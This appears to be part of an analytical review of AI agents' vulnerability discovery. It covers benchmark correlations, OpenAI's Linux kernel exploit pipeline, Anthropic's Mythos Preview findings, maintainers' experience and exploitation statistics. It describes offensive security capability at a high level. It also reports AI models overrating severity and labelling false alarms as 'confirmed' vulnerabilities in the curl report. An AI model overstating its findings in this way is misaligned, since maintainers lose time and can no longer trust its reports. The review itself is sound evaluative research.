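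The researchers compare the bug counts only with how much new code each model reached, and say the two broadly agree. Their results also make it possible to compare the bug counts with performance on the branch tasks, which is more useful.

| Model | Branches reached without feedback | With feedback | Coverage gain in live search | Bugs in live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 55.0% | 0.314 | 7 |
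| GLM-5.2 | 26.7% | 41.7% | 0.290 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3% | 35.0% | 0.298 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3% | 35.0% | 0.282 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0% | 30.0% | 0.250 | 0 |

The models rank in the same order by score with feedback as by bug count, apart from one tie. If the two were unrelated, this would happen about one time in 60. The rank correlation with bug counts is 0.97 for the scores with feedback, 0.90 for coverage and 0.67 for the scores without feedback. The last figure is low because Qwen3.7-Max ranked third without feedback but found no bugs.

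The version with feedback plausibly predicts better because someone searching live software can also run an input, look at the result and try again. A model that is poor at learning from failed attempts will find fewer bugs even if it reads code well. But picking the best of three measures after seeing the results makes a good match more likely, so the match is less surprising than the one-in-60 figure implies.

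Nine of the 18 finds were in the JavaScript engine QuickJS. Without QuickJS, the models found four, three, one, one and zero bugs, still in the same order. A better check is to count only programs that the branch tasks didn't use, since a model might be good at particular programs. In those programs, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2 found three bugs each and the other three models found none. This is consistent with the full results, but six finds are too few to rank five models reliably.

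Each model had only one run per program, so a lead of seven bugs to five could easily reverse in a second run. The live search used a preview version of Qwen3.8-Max, which may differ from the version used for the branch tasks. General ability could also explain the whole pattern.

The scaffold matters even more. All the branch scores in the table come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With a different scaffold, Terminus 2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 20.7% of the branches with feedback, GLM-5.2 10.0%, Kimi-K2.6 3.7% and Qwen3.7-Max none. Going by these scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro should have found the most bugs of the four, but it found fewer bugs than two of the others.

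The order also does not carry over to other kinds of software. *AgentCyberRange* tested three of the five models, and their average success rates without hints were 12.4% for Qwen3.7-Max, 8.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 3.0% for Kimi-K2.6. This is the reverse of their order in the live search of C and C++ programs. With three models, a complete reversal happens by chance one time in six, and two of the three used their makers' own scaffolds for the web tasks. Still, Qwen3.7-Max found more web flaws than either of the others and no bugs in the C and C++ programs, so it is unsafe to predict discovery in one kind of software from a score on another.

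## Large searches for new bugs in live software

Several companies have run far larger searches than the ones in those comparisons, using agents to look for bugs in software that people use now and publishing how many they found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, give two reasons why Anthropic turned to such searches. Mythos Preview was already solving most of the tasks in the company's usual benchmarks, and when it solved a task built on a known bug, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether it had worked out the answer or remembered it.

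An agent can't find a new bug in live software by remembering it, but its results are harder to score. A benchmark has a known number of bugs, so the tester can calculate what share the agent solved, but nobody knows how many bugs live software contains. Suppose one company's agent finds 50 new bugs in 500 programs and another's finds 50 in 50,000. If both companies publish only the number of bugs, the agents look equally good, even though the first found bugs at a hundred times the rate of the second.

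### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026, OpenAI ran the model it later announced as GPT-6 Cyber on the latest version of the Linux kernel. The agents looked mainly for flaws that would give an ordinary user root access (full control of the machine). The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) lists five stages: finding candidates, reproducing them, testing whether an attacker could use them, writing patches, and human review.

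The table follows the search as far as the 948 flaws, using figures from Help Net Security, Punto Informatico and ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*.

| Step | Started with | Ended with |
|---|---|---|
| Choose code to search | Over 40 million lines | 5,034 targets, about 2.8 million lines (7%) |
| Look for flaws | 5,034 targets | 2,308 candidates |
| Reproduce them | 2,308 candidates | 1,724 reproduced (75%) |
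| Write exploits that give root access | 1,238 reproduced flaws | 1,169 working exploits (94%) |
| Group exploits of the same flaw | 1,169 exploits | 948 distinct flaws (81%) |

The agents chose to search code that matters for security and that a user with few privileges can reach, and they found about one root-access flaw per 3,000 lines. That rate can't be applied to the other 93% of the kernel, because the agents left out code they thought such a user couldn't reach. To judge how well they chose, someone would have to search a sample of the code they left out.

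Failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that it isn't there, so the false-alarm rate depends on why the agents didn't reproduce 584 of the candidates. Punto Informatico calls all 584 false positives, which would be 25% of all candidates. TechRadar reports that only 3% of the 584 came from incorrect analysis by the model, which would be about 18 candidates, or less than 1% of the total.

At the exploit stage, the agents succeeded on 94% of the flaws with standard Linux defences switched on. The same model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, probably because the agents had already picked out the flaws that looked exploitable, whereas ExploitGym includes bugs that may be impossible to exploit. A benchmark score can therefore understate how often a model succeeds on bugs it has selected itself.

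OpenAI also had to check which flaw each exploit used. In the early run, 20 exploits used a different bug from the one assigned. If OpenAI had credited them to the assigned bugs, as many as 20 flaws would have looked exploitable without evidence, and some other flaws could have been counted twice. Security researchers check every exploit, patch and severity rating before OpenAI sends anything to the kernel's maintainers.

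The maintainers already knew about some of the 948 flaws. By the end of the ten-day project, they had patched 61 and prepared patches for 43, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299. If these groups don't overlap, they total 403, or 43% of the flaws. Some of the patches and discussions may have started with OpenAI's reports, so the share that other people found first could be lower. A flaw that someone else found in the same weeks shouldn't count as a discovery, but it is still evidence of the model's ability if the agents couldn't read the other person's report.

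There is better evidence that the agents weren't relying on memory when they wrote exploits. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside kernel experts they consulted.

OpenAI also tried the pipeline on an adapted version of the hardened kernel that Google uses for its exploit rewards. The agents produced 21 root exploits, compared with 948 on the ordinary system, but OpenAI spent only $32,936 on this search, about a thirty-seventh of the main budget. Each exploit cost $1,568, less than a quarter more than in the main search. A larger budget might have produced many more exploits, or the agents might have run out of flaws because the hardened kernel exposes less code.

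### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They gave the model a program and its source code but no internet access, and asked it in a prompt of about a paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible flaws, and ran the program to test its guesses. It then reported either a bug, with a proof of concept, or no bug.

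The researchers assigned each copy of the model a different file so that the copies wouldn't keep finding the same bug. They first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then started with the highest-rated files. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads data from the internet might get a 5. A final copy of the model checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. People chose the programs, but the model had to decide where to look within them, which the known-bug benchmarks mostly don't require.

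The researchers concentrated on memory-safety bugs, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. They sent Firefox's developers 112 such bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and all 112 were real. Because of the focus on memory-safety bugs, the early results provide less evidence about flaws that no sanitizer detects, such as a faulty login check.

One bug found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had gone unnoticed by fuzzers and reviewers for 16 years. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each video frame and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame has enough slices, one of them gets that number, and the program then treats an empty position as a real one. Normal videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so they don't trigger the bug. Carlini and colleagues considered it hard to exploit and didn't rate it critical.

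The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Quoting only the successful run would understate the cost of the search by a factor of about 400.

#### A search that counted its failures

Anthropic's internal test on OSS-Fuzz projects comes closest to giving a success rate for live software. Anthropic runs each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points and grades the worst crash the model causes from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of what the program runs).

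| Model | CyberGym score | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | Entry points at tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 67% and 65% | About 250 to 275 each | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 83% | 595 | 10 |

Mythos Preview crashed the program at roughly 8.5% of the entry points, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each did so at just under 4%. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also score about the same on CyberGym, and Mythos Preview scores higher. But Mythos Preview's CyberGym score is only about a quarter higher than Opus 4.6's, while its crash count is more than twice as high. At tier 5, Mythos Preview had ten successes and Opus 4.6 had none.

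These are counts of crashes, not of distinct new bugs. Several entry points in one project can lead to the same faulty code, and maintainers may already know about some of the crashes. Many entry points may lead to no bug, so even a perfect searcher would score well below 100%. These problems affect all three models alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any of the individual rates.

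### How many of Anthropic's findings held up

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers'. The paper gives the partners' total without saying how much code they searched or how much they spent.

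In Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (91%) to be real, including 1,094 (62% of those checked) that were at least high in severity. Anthropic applied the 62% to all 6,202 and estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 real flaws of at least high severity. This assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be real and severe as the checked ones, which may not be true if the clearest reports went to the reviewers first.

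As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate bugs on a public dashboard. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports, including 3,225 without outside review, and knew of 629 patches.

The 94% covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't plan to fix, for instance because the code isn't normally reachable. It is therefore not the share of candidates that are new vulnerabilities. The number of patches is better evidence that maintainers agreed with a finding, as Anthropic acknowledges, but it lags far behind because patches take time. The dashboard combines findings from Mythos Preview with those of other Claude models, so its totals can't be compared with any one model's benchmark score.

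#### Severity

The model's severity ratings have proved less reliable than its bug findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In May's larger sample, 31% of the real bugs that the model had rated high or critical turned out to be neither, so exact agreement on those bugs was at most 69%.

Maintainers were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His comparison covers only findings with a published maintainer rating, and these may not be typical of the rest.

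#### Duplicates and checks by outsiders

Anthropic took months to identify many of the duplicates among its findings. When Garrity examined the company's public list after its August update, two entries were marked as duplicates. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company later found that many findings it had reported to maintainers duplicated others it had found. It stopped counting these and some withdrawn findings, so three of November's totals were lower than October's, even though the search had continued.

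Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of its findings that are real, partly because withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) outnumbered fixed ones (202). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and relists the finding. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings at the time, over twice as many as the list, which is a more serious discrepancy.

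The security expert Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders can't check the data at all. Anthropic says publishing details before a fix would help attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also calls it "fishy" that maintainers had patched almost none of the findings, and rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

The company's list is a partial answer to Schneier. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full report that would be different if the report were changed. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since listing it. In November the list had 7,349 entries, less than a fifth of the dashboard's candidate count. A hash also can't show whether a bug is real or how many searches found nothing.

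### What maintainers received

In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos ran it on the 178,000 lines of code in curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, and sent the report to Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug.

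The report also described about 20 bugs that the model didn't consider vulnerabilities, with hardly any false alarms. So the model was good at noticing mistakes in the code but poor at judging whether they broke a security rule. That judgement depends on what a program is meant to guarantee its users. Known-bug benchmarks rarely test it because someone has already decided that each bug matters.

Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. But he pointed out that those tools came first and had easier bugs to find, as the urn model would predict. To compare the tools fairly, someone would have to run them all on the same version of curl, ideally one from before the first scan.

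In a separate effort, AI produced 45 findings about curl, of which 41 (91%) identified real problems. That share is close to the rates Anthropic reports for its own findings. But even real findings can be of little use to the people who have to deal with them. Stenberg calls the curl problems trivial and mostly theoretical, and says the project may reconsider taking part.

By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg considered the reports far better than before. Halfway to the next release, his team had already confirmed 12 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. All the vulnerabilities confirmed in recent years were of low or medium severity, and the last one rated high dated from October 2023. Catalogued vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel also rose, from roughly 500 per release to nearly 2,000, according to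 figures from kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman reported by TechSpot (2026). Many people and tools contributed to these increases, so they can't be credited to any one model.

Maintainers' time also limits the later counts. Anthropic says a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. A better model could therefore double the number of candidates without changing the number of patches.

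### Searches that start from an old bug

Some searches for new bugs begin with known ones. In a variant search, the agent studies an already fixed flaw and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. After the fix to the caption code, for example, the agent might look to see whether the library also copies artists' names without checking their length. Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, began by looking for variants of known bugs.

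OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, about an initiative to find and fix flaws in open-source software, describes a system that takes old CVE entries, works out the pattern behind each flaw and searches many projects for related ones. Other agents judge the results, and the system removes duplicates and likely false alarms before security engineers confirm the rest by hand. The security company Trail of Bits, which worked on the project, found the models especially good at this kind of search and uncovered many additional issues. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) also describes privately reporting a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers fixed them almost immediately.

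Variant search lies between exploiting a known bug and finding an unknown one. The agent knows from the old bug what kind of mistake to look for, which makes a flaw easier to recognise. The old bug may also suggest where to look, since programmers often copy code or repeat a habit. But the agent doesn't know whether the mistake occurs anywhere else, and if it does, the agent still has to find it, trigger it and judge whether it matters.

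Known-bug benchmarks probably predict success at variant search better than success at an open search, because variant search starts with understanding a published flaw. Remembering thousands of old CVE entries can inflate a model's benchmark score, but in variant search it also helps the model find new bugs by giving it more patterns to look for. If most of the bugs a model finds are variants, though, the total is weak evidence that the model could find an unfamiliar kind of flaw, such as the slice-numbering mistake in FFmpeg.

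### Closed-source programs and human help

Most commercial software comes without source code, so anyone looking for bugs in it has to work from the compiled program. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) built an agent called SLYP for this and used it to find 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in system services and eight in kernel drivers. Microsoft paid $203,000 in bounties for the work, which independently confirms that at least some of the flaws mattered.

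The researchers also compared SLYP with ordinary coding agents on 20 Windows components that contained 64 vulnerable functions. SLYP found all 64, OpenAI's Codex found 61 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. An older analysis tool found at most 35 and raised many false alarms. The agents then had to prove their findings by writing a program that crashed the component. SLYP did this in 67.5% of cases, while Codex and Claude Code, with their standard tools, never did.

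Codex identified 95% of the vulnerable functions, but it would score zero under a rule like CyberGym's, which requires a crash. It failed to trigger crashes at least partly because it lacked tools, since the ordinary agents did much better once the researchers gave them SLYP's tools for examining and debugging Windows programs. An agent that scores low on triggering known bugs could similarly be good at recognising new ones.

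People helped SLYP choose where to look by giving it a list of the functions that outsiders can call and a description of the type of flaw to find. In the main test, the target flaws were mostly errors that occur when two requests use the same memory at once.

Researchers at Arizona State University describe their use of agents in more detail in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*. They found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, mostly by using Claude Opus 4.6 together with a fuzzer. In one case, the agent identified groups of related functions and directed the fuzzer to focus on them. The fuzzer then triggered a timing bug that had gone undetected through more than four years of continuous fuzzing and review. The agent worked out the cause from the crash report within several hours, without human help.

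The agent needed human help to exploit that bug. It spent two days trying to get past one of the kernel's defences, until an expert suggested using an unrelated networking feature to delay a step. The expert also had to point out which kinds of memory the exploit could use. The team won a $10,000 bounty, but someone reading a record that listed only the exploit and the model would credit the agent with the expert's work. As in Firefox, Opus 4.6 was much more useful for finding bugs than for exploiting them.

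The same team searched XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, by asking about every combination of code module and type of flaw. Apple had already fixed some of the bugs the team found, but the fixes weren't yet in its published source code, which lags behind the version on its devices. One new bug, a size check written the wrong way round, had been in macOS for two and a half years. The researchers say it is trivial to spot for someone who reads the right lines and knows what to look for, but that a fuzzer would have needed an elaborate setup to trigger it.

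Finding a bug in code that experts have already read is some evidence of skill beyond fuzzing. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Forescout, a security company, used AI tools to find four new vulnerabilities in OpenNDS, a program that manages access to public networks. Forescout's own staff had missed one of the four when they manually analysed the code containing it. The company had also tested 50 models on its own tasks, and all 50 completed the vulnerability research tasks, so those results can't predict which of the models will find more bugs.

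### What a count needs

A count of new bugs can measure an agent's capability only if it comes with six other pieces of information. The amount of code searched and the money spent show how much opportunity the agent had. The number of false alarms shows how much work it took to find the real bugs, and removing duplicates keeps one mistake from being counted several times. Severity separates dangerous flaws from trivial ones. A record of human help shows how much of the work the agent did itself. A dash in the table means the published account doesn't give that information alongside the count.

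| Search | Code searched | Money | False alarms | Duplicates | Severity | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Linux kernel | 2.8 million lines | $1.2 million | Accounts conflict | Grouped by flaw | All 948 give root access | People reviewed every exploit |
| Anthropic, OpenBSD | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | – | – | One main bug described | None after the first prompt for almost all finds |
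| Anthropic, OSS-Fuzz projects | One run at each of 7,000 entry points | – | Crashes only | – | Five tiers | – |
| Anthropic, open-source scan | Over 1,000 projects | – | 6% of those reviewed | Own duplicates removed | Rated by Claude, outside firms and maintainers | Outside firms reviewed 17% |
| Mythos on curl | 178,000 lines | – | Three of five | – | One low | Curl's team checked all five |

OpenAI's kernel search comes closest to filling every column, but even a complete row doesn't show what share of the flaws the agents found, because nobody knows how many they missed. The test on 7,000 entry points gives a success rate per attempt because it counts the runs that found nothing. Heelan's 100 runs with o3 also gave a rate per attempt, but for a bug he already knew about.

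OpenAI could use other people's discoveries to estimate how much its agents missed. Suppose outside researchers had independently found 600 root-access flaws in the same 2.8 million lines by the end of October, and 300 of them were among OpenAI's 948. The agents would have found 50% of the outsiders' flaws. As with capture–recapture, that figure would overestimate the share of all flaws the agents found if both groups favoured the easy ones. To compare two models, a tester could run both on that version of the kernel with the same budget and check their findings against the same 600 flaws.

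## Records of disclosures and attacks

Attackers can do without new vulnerabilities by studying a published patch, working out what it fixed and attacking machines that haven't installed it. If they mostly use such known vulnerabilities (n-days), benchmarks built on known bugs directly measure much of the skill they need, and it matters less whether the scores also predict the ability to find new ones. Public records of disclosures and attacks give some idea of how much attackers rely on known and new vulnerabilities.

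### Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, but the 141 exploited from January to August exceeded the 127 for all of 2025.

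Google counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. The last row of the table is the difference between the first two, assuming that the 141 and the 127 include the zero-days.

| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 10.6 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days | 2.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

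Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth came from n-days. The table supports this only narrowly, with n-days accounting for four of the seven extra vulnerabilities a month. Because the zero-day averages are rounded, the n-day share of the growth could be anywhere from 43% to 72%. Zero-days still made up more than 60% of the total in 2026. They rose from 8 to 11 a month, an increase of more than a third, though TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) calls the rise marginal.

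The change in severity is clearer. Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. The rest stayed at about eight a month, so the entire increase came from high-risk ones.

Google's explanation for the growth in n-days is tentative. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the researchers as saying "it is possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches and disclosures than to look for zero-days. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* gives some direct evidence that attackers use AI both to analyse disclosed flaws and to find new ones. It describes a North Korean group that used AI to analyse CVE entries and check proofs of concept, and criminals who used a language model to find an unknown flaw in an administration tool and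 write an exploit that bypassed its two-factor login. Google says its own discovery of the flaw may have prevented a mass attack.

### Whether attackers gain more from n-days or zero-days

The security-data company VulnCheck keeps a longer list of exploited vulnerabilities, and n-days make up much more of it. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, roughly Google's definition of a zero-day, and the other 77% were n-days.

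The two counts differ partly because Google's covers vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the same eight months, while VulnCheck's includes older ones that attackers had only recently started using. A zero-day enters Google's count as soon as someone discloses it, but a bug disclosed in August and first attacked in November would be missing. Zero-days therefore make up a larger share of Google's count than they would of a count of everything attackers started using.

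The two sources also show different trends, so it isn't clear that zero-day attacks are becoming more common. VulnCheck added 884 vulnerabilities to its list in 2025, and attackers had exploited 29% of them, or about 21 a month, by the day each was published. The rate fell to 19 a month in the first half of 2026, while Google's zero-day count rose over roughly the same period.

Neither list measures what attackers gained, because each vulnerability counts once whether attackers used it on one machine or a million. Zero-days can be worth more per use. Ablon and Bogart (2017) point out in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that attackers need zero-days for organisations that install every patch, while n-days are enough for the rest. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, also rely on zero-days. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the vulnerabilities linked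 to ransomware in 2025 first became known through zero-day attacks.

Known-bug benchmarks are most relevant to n-day attacks. ExploitBench gives an agent a description of the bug and a patch, which an attacker also has after an open-source project releases a fix. A high score is therefore direct evidence that a model could help with such attacks, at least on similar software.

### How quickly attackers use a disclosed bug

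Once a defender's discovery is made public, attackers can exploit it as an n-day, as happened with a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, found the flaw, which let outsiders run commands on a machine without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Help Net Security reports that the attackers stole data and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

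The published accounts contain no evidence that these attackers used AI. But the case shows that a discovery can make users who are slow to patch less safe for a while. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching within three days in its most urgent cases, which would have been just soon enough here.

For most vulnerabilities on VulnCheck's list, the first evidence of exploitation appears more than a month after the CVE entry is published. The median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the number exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at roughly 200, compared with 196 and 194 in Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. The drop in the median therefore probably comes from vulnerabilities that attackers began exploiting after the first month.

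The median could have shortened because attackers got faster or because detection did, since it measures when somebody found evidence of an attack. The share of newer vulnerabilities on the list can also rise simply because more are being published. The number of vulnerabilities published rose 45% from the previous half-year, while the number newly exploited rose only 10%.

In Ablon and Bogart's study, human exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability they had found into a working exploit, and they finished almost a third of the exploits in a week or less. An attack four days after disclosure is therefore fast, but it was possible before AI agents, particularly for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands directly.

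### Attacks on bugs that AI found

Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The list combines Garrity's own record of Anthropic's findings with data from a research initiative at Berkeley, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity compares the 1.3% with a general rate of 1.4% and concludes that AI-found bugs are no more likely to be exploited than others.

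That comparison is uneven because the 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities first seen exploited in the half-year, including old ones, divided by the number published in the same half-year. It implies that about 35,000 were published. The roughly 200 exploited within 31 days of publication are about 0.6% of those. By that measure, attackers exploited AI-found bugs about twice as often as new bugs in general.

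This comparison isn't exact either, because some of the AI-found bugs had been public for longer than 31 days. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The data are compatible with AI-found bugs being either ordinary targets or unusually attractive ones.

Google's data give some reason to expect the second. Half of the vulnerabilities it identified as probably AI-found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It rated 39% of the AI-found group as low-risk, against 69% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to which software people have their agents search. A team that searches only login systems and network software will find a higher proportion of serious bugs than one that searches everything, even if its agent is no better.

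Garrity counted 126 published CVE entries from the 23,019 findings that Anthropic had reported for Project Glasswing, and one of the 126 had been exploited. He argues that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery have been overhyped. The small share of findings with CVE entries is weak support for this, because most of the findings were unreviewed and many real bugs never get an entry. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, because he identified more than 150 findings that Anthropic still had not published after the deadline in its own policy.

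A low exploitation rate could also result from successful defense. If a company uses AI to find a bug and most users install the fix before attackers can exploit it, the bug may never appear in an attack record. The bug may still have been dangerous, and the model that found it may still have been useful to an attacker.

### When two parties find the same bug

Suppose an attacker secretly holds exploits for five bugs in a web browser, and an AI agent working for the browser's developers finds 100 bugs. If the 100 include none of the attacker's five, all five exploits still work after the developers fix what the agent found, and the attacker can also use the 100 against people who don't update. If the 100 include all five, the attacker needs new exploits to attack people who update.

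The more likely outcome depends on the rate of rediscovery, which is the chance that two parties independently find the same bug. Two 2017 studies measured this rate in different ways and got different results.

#### A private stock of exploits

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from a group they call BUSBY, whose researchers found vulnerabilities and developed exploits between 2002 and 2016. They split the period into intervals and calculated the share of the group's stock of vulnerabilities that other people had discovered and disclosed in each. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over all 14 years, the share was 40%.

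Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long an exploit's vulnerability stayed secret, using 127 exploits with suitable records. More than half of the vulnerabilities in the full set were still secret when the study ended, and leaving them out would have made the estimate too low. They therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts each such exploit as having lasted at least until the end of the study. The estimated average life was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

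Their preferred model assumes that the risk of discovery stays constant over time. The chance that somebody discloses a given vulnerability within t years is then

1 − e^(−t/6.9)

For one year this gives 13.5%, more than twice the 5.76% that people usually quote from the study. The two figures can differ because the lower one is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, and because the survival analysis left out 80 of the 207 exploits, including those for abandoned software that nobody will patch. But 5.76% is probably too low for a newly found bug in software that somebody still maintains.

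Others in the trade thought that exploits lasted much less than seven years. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the zero-day seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year. In Ablon and Bogart's own data, vulnerabilities that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted a similar time, 1.4 years on average. The exploits Brown described and the vulnerabilities BUSBY bought may have been easier to find, or more people may have known about them from the start.

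#### Duplicate bug reports

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead used the bug records of four software projects. It counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if a second party reported it independently before it became public. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, 12.7% were rediscovered. The table shows both studies' results.

| Study | Bugs | Time allowed for a second find | Share found again |
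|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's stock of exploits | 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's stock of exploits | One year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's stock of exploits | 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome (1,798 bugs) | Until the bug became public | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | Until the bug became public | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android (352 bugs) | Until the bug became public | 21.9% |
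| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL (57 bugs) | Until the bug became public | About 3.5% |

The figures for Chrome and Firefox are corrections to the paper's first version, which put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, as Naked Security reported at the time. Herr and colleagues then learned that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own fuzzing system, so they checked the duplicates by hand and removed these repeats. They still counted bugs found by both Google's fuzzers and an outsider, reasoning that an attacker could also run a fuzzer.

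For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat finds came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart's 90-day figure of 0.87% is therefore a closer comparison with the other study's 12.7% than their yearly figure of 5.76%, and the gap between the studies is wider than the yearly figure suggests.

Differences in who was searching probably explain much of the gap. People who report bugs for rewards often use the same tools on the same code, and publicity can lead many of them to search the same component. In 2015, after a researcher presented a serious flaw in Android's media library, Stagefright, several people independently reported related flaws. BUSBY's researchers may have looked for different bugs by different methods, as Ablon and Bogart suggest.

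Both studies probably underestimate how often two parties know about the same bug, because their data omit second finders who keep quiet. A leak from the US National Security Agency gives a rare look at a real attacker's stock of vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already found and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, but they caution against treating this as a 20% rate, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock leaked.

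#### Whether patching disarms an attacker

Even at the higher rates, an attacker with several exploits for the same program would probably still have one that works after a year. Suppose an attacker has three, each with a 13.5% chance of being lost within a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.135³, or about one in 400. If each has a 50% chance of being lost, it is one in eight.

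Repeatedly finding and patching bugs may make it harder for attackers to find new ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concluded that it does, using rediscovery of bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, to measure how hard bugs are to find.

All these rates come from before AI agents did much of the searching. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, rediscovery should become more common, for the same reason shared fuzzers produce duplicates. The best hint from 2026 is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. By the end of the project, people were publicly reporting or discussing 32% of the flaws, well above the 2017 rates, though OpenAI's own reports may have prompted some of the discussion.

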